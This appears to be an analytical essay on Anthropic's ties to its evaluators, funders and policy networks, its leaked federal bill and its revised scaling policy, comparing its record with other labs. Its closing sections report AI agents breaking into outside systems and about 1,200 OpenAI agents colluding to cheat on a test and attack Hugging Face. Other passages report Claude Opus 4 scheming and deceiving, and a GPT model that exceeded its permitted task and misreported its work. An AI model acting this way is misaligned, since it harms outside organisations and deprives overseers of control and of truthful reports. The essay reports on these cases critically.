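Apart from any redactions, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the assessment work took place before the October announcement of employee-like access, so later assessments may go deeper.

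Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not reached a conclusion, so Anthropic did not suppress a finding. But Anthropic presumably knew its own figures, and the split would help outsiders judge its claim to put safety first. Anthropic could reduce suspicion by letting METR finish the check, even if METR could publish only a rough range.

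METR disclosed one personal conflict of interest, involving a team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Such offers usually stay private, and METR deserves credit for reporting this one. The disclosure also shows that Anthropic was trying to hire someone from the organisation assessing it.

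METR also said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Few grantees or contractors acknowledge in print that the subject of a report could punish them for what it says.

The report appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and its main finding could both frighten the public and attract investors. A critic who thinks METR exaggerates danger to help Anthropic would see this as confirmation. But METR also published figures that weaken the finding. Its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how the data were analysed, and fell to 1.4 times when models from all developers were included. An evaluator who wanted to advertise Anthropic or alarm people would have had good reason to omit those figures.

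Most people learned of the finding through the press. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes METR as "an independent monitoring group". That fairly describes METR's funding, but it could mislead readers into thinking that METR can monitor whatever it chooses.

### Has METR gone easy on Anthropic?

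METR's record gives some evidence on whether the need for access softens its conclusions. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that a model would sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions were "justified on balance" by reasons the company had made public. METR's staff admitted at the time that they had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that their methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review.

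The next spring METR was much more critical of Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic had published a risk report that covered the danger of AI automating AI research. METR (2026) agreed with the report's overall conclusion but wrote that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions and the difficulty of getting well-judged answers to them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

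Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access again, and more of it than before. This is some evidence against the theory that evaluators must flatter a lab to keep working with it. However, METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its conclusion. A report that a model was too dangerous to release would be a harder test of the relationship.

METR published another disagreement in November. Anthropic's August risk report had judged the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July to be low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This matters more than a complaint about survey design, because a lab that crosses its own threshold usually has to act.

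In these reviews, METR tends to accept the reassuring conclusion while criticising the argument for it. Nothing in them suggests that METR is afraid to contradict Anthropic, but we would expect the same pattern from an honest evaluator if the risk really was low and from a cautious one that wanted to keep its access. To tell which explanation is right, someone with no ties to Anthropic would need to review the same private evidence and say whether they would have reached the same conclusion, and no one has done this.

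### The evaluator that Anthropic pays

Anthropic's other large evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. On 18 September 2026, four weeks before it set out its criteria for independence, Anthropic announced that Accenture would test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Faculty, a specialist AI business that Accenture owns, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to develop this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

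Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that, when announcing the work, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better but said that neither existed yet. Accenture is also an Anthropic customer, the largest user of its programming tool Claude Code, and it helps its own clients adopt the kind of products it will be testing.

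Accenture would receive $200 million a year if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to it, roughly 0.3 per cent of its yearly revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture as a whole could afford to lose that. But the people at Faculty who do the evaluations could depend on the contract for most of their work, and a harsh report might put it at risk. Accenture's senior managers have a further reason to keep relations with Anthropic friendly, because Accenture does other business with Anthropic's technology.

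Companies pay their own financial auditors, and most audits are honest, but auditors work under legal duties, professional standards and the threat of investor lawsuits. Embedded evaluators so far have none of these constraints. Anthropic itself says there are no standards for what they should see or how they should report it. Accenture can hire hundreds of people quickly, which METR cannot, but that capacity is not evidence of independence.

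On money alone, METR would be a much better choice than Accenture. METR's weaknesses are its small size and its staff's friendships with lab employees. Accenture has fewer known social ties to Anthropic but much larger commercial ones. Using both makes sense if they report separately and readers can compare the reports, because one report might include a fault that the other evaluator had a reason to overlook. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and in October was in early talks with Hugging Face, among others.

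The AI Evaluator Forum's letter proposes some of the missing rules, including the condition that labs rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". According to Bak-Coleman, the idea of embedding evaluators in labs is borrowed from nuclear safety. In the United States, government inspectors work full-time at each nuclear power plant, and the operator can't choose them or remove them because it disliked a report. Evaluators at AI labs will lack that protection as long as they are there by invitation, and a letter from evaluators can't provide it.

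### Redwood, Apollo and Epoch

Redwood Research fits Bass's description better than METR does, because Coefficient Giving funds it directly. The $36 million grant to Redwood would cover more than three months' spending at an organisation ten times METR's size. If Coefficient Giving's budget depends on Anthropic shares, Redwood has a clear indirect interest in them.

Redwood's best-known investigation was at OpenAI, after agents being tested there broke into Hugging Face. An evaluator with an interest in Anthropic's success would have a reason to be too harsh on a competitor, whereas the usual complaint is that evaluators are too lenient. METR and Redwood also tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found several weaknesses in three weeks. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.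 The findings look like ordinary, competent criticism, and OpenAI had invited the evaluators. The same small circle did much of the work on both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's staff list includes Ryan Greenblatt, formerly Redwood's chief scientist.

Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, provides one of the clearest examples of an evaluator giving a lab unwelcome advice. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally, because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published the advice in its report on the model and said it had since dealt with the problem. Publishing the advice was easier because the early version never reached the public, but Apollo could not have known beforehand that Anthropic would publish it.

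In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the questions and answers, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch kept back a separate set for independent tests.

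Epoch explained that its contract had stopped it from naming OpenAI earlier, and accepted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to do so. There is no good evidence that the benchmark was biased. But for six weeks readers judged it without knowing about OpenAI's involvement, which most of them would have wanted to know, and they learned of it only when OpenAI had a result to advertise. Because Epoch had signed away its right to disclose this, its readers could not tell that information was missing. METR's right to say that Anthropic has removed evidence is valuable because it helps prevent this problem.

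## Do the ties tilt public policy towards Anthropic?

Organisations that Moskovitz and Tuna fund have paid for advisers in Congress, supported a research centre whose staff went to the White House, and given money to journalism programmes. Many of the people involved favour rules that Anthropic also favours. Reporters have documented the payments well, but they haven't shown that anyone used the money to help Anthropic. A publication that Coefficient Giving funds was one of the draft's harshest critics when Anthropic's draft AI law leaked in October 2026.

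### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to a summary of the story in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), three senators who were leading work on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled plans to license AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people to work temporarily in Congress or the federal government.

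The critics in Politico's story feared that the fellows would focus Congress on long-term dangers and distract it from more immediate rules that would constrain technology companies. By their account, Open Philanthropy helped AI companies by delaying regulation. Anthropic's opponents now argue almost the opposite, that the same network helps Anthropic by bringing about regulation.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is one of the organisations that place such fellows. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. For comparison, Lazzaro notes that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

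According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow supported export controls while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched them at the federal bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but Banks's office did not answer.

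Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work. It has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls the programme a conflict of interest. He has a point under the National Academies' definition, which concerns circumstances rather than conduct. In 2023 Moskovitz still personally owned Anthropic shares, and the fellows he helped to fund were advising on laws that could affect the shares' value. But showing that a fellow moved a bill the way a donor wanted would require drafts, emails or testimony from the fellow's office, and neither Lazzaro nor the Examiner cites any.

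### A White House hire

Jason Matheny, later one of Anthropic's first trustees, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026), which is based on government documents, reports that Matheny recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help write the administration's AI policy.

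Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked at the White House, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost, which they did not do for the congressional fellowships.

Buchanan later helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls in place. The Examiner presents this as a case of people with links to technology interests entering government and pursuing those interests. Senator Ted Cruz had made a similar argument in 2024 letters to federal agencies, in which he named Moskovitz.

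The dates fit this account poorly. Open Philanthropy was funding CSET two years before Anthropic existed, and when Matheny hired Buchanan, Anthropic was new and had no products on sale. Anthropic wrote its letter about export controls years later. The controls also protect OpenAI and Google from Chinese competitors as much as they protect Anthropic.

The Examiner concedes that ties to CSET don't mean its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the paper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. But Matheny chose a colleague from the centre he had founded, which would deserve scrutiny in any field.

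### Grants to journalists

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters it places at news organisations such as Bloomberg, the *Guardian* and NBC News. Its largest donor is Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 16 fellows of 2025 and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. It concluded that the donors were paying for stories that amplified their own concerns.

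The review has no comparison group. Reporters without fellowships also write about deepfakes, chatbots that encourage self-harm and the energy that data centres use, so the Examiner would have to show that Tarbell's fellows do so more often than their colleagues. Some of these subjects are also far from the extinction risks that most worry effective altruists.

The clearest conflict in the review involves a story by the NBC News fellow about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its opponents. One of those opponents, the Future of Life Institute, also funds Tarbell. NBC disclosed this to its readers. Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors have any control over what fellows write.

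### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Amodei responded a week later with a statement that stressed his company's work with federal agencies and called for "policy over politics" (Nextgov, 2025, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*).

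Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he claims that only Anthropic could easily follow the strict rules it wants, so those rules would eliminate start-ups and open-source models as competitors.

The rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would exempt start-ups. They would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies affected. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, so Anthropic could lose a lot of money under its own proposal.

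Such rules could still protect large companies from medium-sized ones. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company that had just reached $500 million in revenue would spend a tenth of its revenue on it. Anthropic, which took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, would spend about 0.1 per cent. But OpenAI and Google could afford the cost just as easily, so the rules would benefit a group of about five companies. To favour Anthropic over the others, the rules would have to require things that Anthropic already does and they don't.

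Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government, and technology investors often gain from lighter regulation, though this doesn't refute his argument.

Many people in the network also held their views long before they could profit from them through Anthropic. Open Philanthropy began to fund AI safety in 2015, and Amodei was working on the risks by 2016, so they probably did not invent the danger to help a company founded in 2021. However, someone who believes in the danger can still write the details of a law to suit an employer. A company's drafts are better evidence of whether this has happened than its founders' early opinions.

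### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been confidentially circulating to congressional offices. Anthropic had asked Congress in June not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

Under the draft, independent evaluators would assess frontier labs for catastrophic risks. A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluator would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

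Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. It would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and meet the damage and casualty thresholds already used in California's SB 53.

The draft would preempt, or override, some state laws. It would replace state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave laws on child safety and civil rights alone. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

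Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model on sale can help people make a biological weapon, and warns the Commerce Department. The department's lawyers would have to build their own case, because the court would owe no deference to the evaluator or the department. The judge would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. California could not order a suspension in the meantime.

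Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI criticised the rules for evaluators, who could certify themselves. He expected them to compete for the labs' business by offering the cheapest, least bothersome audits. Hashim thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, although he preferred the draft's provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

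Bullock had objected to preemption before. In July, Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that another proposal, the Great American AI Act, was the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but that as written it was worse than nothing because it would override so many state laws. He was therefore holding Anthropic to a standard he had already applied to others.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino defended the draft as a translation of the company's published proposals that left out some of what it wanted. He said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a law that doesn't constrain regulation, and that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. He promised to revise the wording on preemption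 so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. Cimino's fear of abuse is also reasonable, and Hashim traces the draft to a company that the executive branch had already targeted. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a disaster is more likely to come from an official who blocks a safe model or a court that is slow to block a dangerous one.

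Hashim and Encode both criticized Anthropic over the bill. If the funders, fellows and advocates worked as a lobby for the company, they should have defended the bill or kept quiet. Hashim, who writes for Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, wrote that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won out over its concern for safety. Encode is often on Anthropic's side, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that the two supported AI safety rules in Massachusetts that OpenAI opposed. Within days, the criticism from Hashim and Encode led Anthropic to promise changes.

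This is good evidence against a coordinated lobby, but it supports the narrower suspicion that Anthropic will ask for weaker rules in private than it calls for in public. Most of the benefits would have applied to every frontier lab. The public reaction also doesn't show how congressional staff, including any fellows, treated the draft before it leaked.

### Amodei's answer to Calvin

After Cimino's statement, Calvin published a list of nine things Anthropic had done that he found hard to reconcile with its concern for safety. They included the draft bill, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending to speed up AI research, and a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for incidents where Claude had hacked outsiders' systems. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

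Amodei replied on X, in a post that Mowshowitz reprints. He thanked Calvin and said that companies of Anthropic's size should face harsh criticism almost every day. He accepted that the company could have handled the letter and the draft bill better. He argued that the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business that predated the calls to slow down.

He then gave his own list of choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as its support for California's safety law, its strict safeguards against biological weapons and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. He also defended the "race to the top", arguing that other companies take far more notice of an example when a leader sets it.

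Anthropic's sacrifices were real, as Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks other pressures forced some of the decisions. They count against the theory that Anthropic supports safety only when it is profitable, but they don't address Calvin's legal objection to the bill. The argument about leadership can also justify almost anything that keeps Anthropic ahead.

### The proposals to pace AI

The draft bill did not include Amodei's newest ideas. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors and because the agents that broke out at OpenAI had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet.

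His plan had three steps. First, every lab would host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the call. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the labs to slow down voluntarily without asking for anything in return, and that he preferred to let product liability discipline them. However, a lab that slowed down alone might lose its customers to one that didn't.

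Critics who favour regulation worried instead about the industry's role in it. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought President Trump was foolish to oppose regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Whether a slowdown would favour Anthropic depends on how a law defines it. If every lab worked at half its usual speed, a rival three months behind would need six months to reach Anthropic's present level, so Anthropic's lead would last longer. If the limit applied only to the most capable models, the rival could catch up while Anthropic waited. The support from Altman and Musk suggests that they didn't see the plan as a trap, but they also run large labs and could benefit from any protection against newcomers.

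In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast labs can use AI to improve AI. A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He notes that a White House accord on superintelligence has recommended steps similar to his first one.

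The outline treats state law differently from the leaked draft. Amodei now wants a federal law to be "primarily" a "floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also says companies that comply should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points. Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The essay sets out principles, but the exact wording of a bill will matter more, as it did in October.

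### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors paid for campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums but can't coordinate their spending with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, opposes strict state regulation of AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that it was starting with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

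Employees also gave directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* analysed official filings up to the end of March 2026.

| Source of money | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's first backers | Over $100 million | Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | $20 million | Public First Action |
| Anthropic employees | Over $880,000 in 302 donations | Mainly candidates' campaigns |
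| OpenAI employees | Over $300,000 in 162 donations | Mainly candidates' campaigns |
| Anthropic employees | About $119,000 | AnthroPAC, the company's own committee |

These figures leave out the last months of the campaign, when spending is usually heaviest. On these figures, Anthropic's opponents started with at least five times as much money as Anthropic gave to Public First Action. By the time of Transformer's analysis, the AI super PACs had directed about $25 million towards particular races, far more than the employees donated. But candidates can spend direct donations on staff and messages they choose, so each donated dollar may be worth more to them than a dollar of super PAC spending.

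Anthropic's employees gave the most to Alex Bores ($186,000) and Scott Wiener (more than $110,000). One person can give a candidate at most $7,000 across a primary and a general election, so at least 27 employees must have donated to Bores. Staff at Coefficient Giving and Redwood Research also donated to both men. Anthropic says its employees make political donations as private citizens.

Bores was the main author of New York's law on frontier AI, and Wiener led the effort to pass California's. Both laws impose duties on large AI developers, and Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden them. Anthropic employees were therefore helping to elect Bores and Wiener, whose laws the company was later willing to see Congress replace.

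## Do the labs differ in practice?

The labs differ, but none has been the most careful in every respect. Anthropic has supported safety laws that its largest rivals opposed, and it accepted a costly dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. But it withdrew its best-known safety promise in February 2026, and its models, like OpenAI's, broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that did badly on safety tests.

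### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first safety framework of its kind. Under its if-then commitments, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model showed a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Taken at face value, this means Anthropic would stop if its safeguards were inadequate.

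Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group. One of them is protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from state-sponsored theft.

Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards but let the company lower them if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without similar protection. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new version begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if its competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

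The policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research also changed. Under the old version, once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic no longer promises to make that case when a model reaches it. Anthropic may be close to the new threshold. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR used a different baseline from the policy's and attributed only part of the speedup to AI.

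Anthropic promised more openness in return. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, which can also cover models it uses only internally. It will also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and grade its own progress, but the goals are not binding. It kept all its existing safeguards and said it would try to match any more effective protection that a competitor introduces at a similar cost. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

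Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the revision. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone.

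### Karnofsky's defence and Habryka's objection

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in a post on the day it came out. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he worked for Anthropic. He now thinks nobody knows enough to write good binding rules for future models, so a rigid promise can force a company to do the wrong thing.

He also argues that the old policy discouraged honesty. If Anthropic's staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to stop, perhaps for years, or meet security standards that he considers out of reach. This gave staff a reason to conclude that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. He thinks a promise works best when it is ambitious but achievable. His example is the effort to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which needed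 the cooperation of many departments. He believes that effort would have achieved less without the policy.

Karnofsky doesn't rule out Anthropic pausing alone in some future circumstances. But in the political climate of early 2026, he expected such a pause to make the company look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He wished the original policy had not sounded so much like a promise to pause.

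Oliver Habryka, the critic of Good Ventures who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, calls Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable" and says the company was right to abandon it, in remarks reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He objects that Anthropic gained from a promise it was never going to keep. He says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, so that it couldn't give in to temptation. He thinks this made it socially acceptable to work there.

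Habryka's written example is from 2023, when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and complained about "exceedingly lazy takes". After the revision, Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the text was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he found consistent over time.

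Habryka has the stronger argument about the promise. An ordinary reader of the old policy, or of Hubinger's defence of it, would have expected Anthropic to pause. The escape clause doesn't justify the change, because it applied when a competitor reached a dangerous capability first and, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic is now willing to get there first itself. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what and who had relied on it. Mowshowitz quotes one from Ruben Bloom, who says that Anthropic employees defended their work to him in 2022 by saying the company would not push the frontier of AI. Later they pointed to the safety policy instead. Neither assurance still holds.

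Karnofsky has a stronger case for the change itself. He has a large conflict of interest, since his household owns Anthropic shares and the revision removed a rule that could have stopped the company from selling new models. But Habryka, who has no such interest, had told Anthropic's staff for years that they could not keep their promises to defend against state-backed hackers. An earlier forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, raised a similar doubt about the company's promise to withstand corporate spies.

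Williams and Freund, who work at the research group GovAI, disliked the revision at first but later accepted it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody will keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They add that if no company can be careful alone, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation than it had been.

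Nathan Calvin of Encode objects to Anthropic's less noticed "frontier compliance framework", a separate document it wrote to satisfy laws that now require some labs to publish a safety framework. Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to create such a weaker alternative to its main policy, and that the document contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both changes by saying Anthropic needs flexibility.

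### What other labs did with their promises

OpenAI also broke a promise. In July 2023 it said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded it that month. In April 2025 OpenAI adopted an escape clause like Anthropic's, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

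Google and xAI have broken smaller promises. Google had promised to publish safety information with major releases, but it published the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest companies have generally weakened their commitments.

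Counting broken promises would be unfair to whichever company promised most, since a company that promises nothing has none to break. Anthropic's old policy produced some safeguards before the company revised it, while OpenAI's promise of computing power mostly led to disappointment. But Anthropic also recruited staff and won goodwill because of its promise, so it's reasonable to judge the company by it.

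### Models held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from the public because it was so good at hacking. Selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

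The warning about Mythos described a real danger, though some people suspected it was advertising. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but a less certain gain in finding them. Amodei counts the delay among the choices that cost Anthropic money. It presumably did, but it also brought enormous publicity and a close relationship with the organisations that got early access.

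OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed a newspaper report that it had cancelled the release, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the task it had permission to do and whether it reported truthfully what it had done. A model that fails both may do something its user didn't allow and then hide it.

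Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for the decision. OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1 the day before its annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson considers the theory that OpenAI was trying to make its technology sound exciting, but notes that investors were reacting badly to such news at the time.

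The decision did not cover the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI went on selling. On the day of the cancellation, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models had. OpenAI also said it would keep building on the same underlying model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

OpenAI has also paused training, in July and again in September 2026. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that, after the second pause, the company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Both pauses followed embarrassing incidents, so they are weaker evidence of caution than a pause that nobody was demanding. Still, OpenAI paused unilaterally, which Anthropic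 had stopped promising to do seven months earlier, and few people called OpenAI deluded for doing so.

### AI agents that entered other systems

Four of the leading labs have admitted that their AI agents accessed other organisations' computers without permission. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the main cases up to October.

| Lab | What its AI did | How the public found out |
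|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face in July and entered an Australian health statistics portal in June | Hugging Face reported a break-in and OpenAI later named its own models; Australia's prime minister announced the other case |
| Anthropic | Entered the systems of three organisations, with a fourth case found later | Anthropic announced the cases after reviewing its tests |
| Google | Hacked three companies in May | Google confirmed it in September after a newspaper asked |
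| Meta | Hacked one company | Meta announced it in August |

The attack on Hugging Face was the most alarming. METR and Redwood Research investigated it and found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working separately, had used a shared message board to cheat on a test. Around 700 of them took part in the attack to try to get the answers. OpenAI had missed several chances to notice, the first in late May, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). The immediate damage was limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

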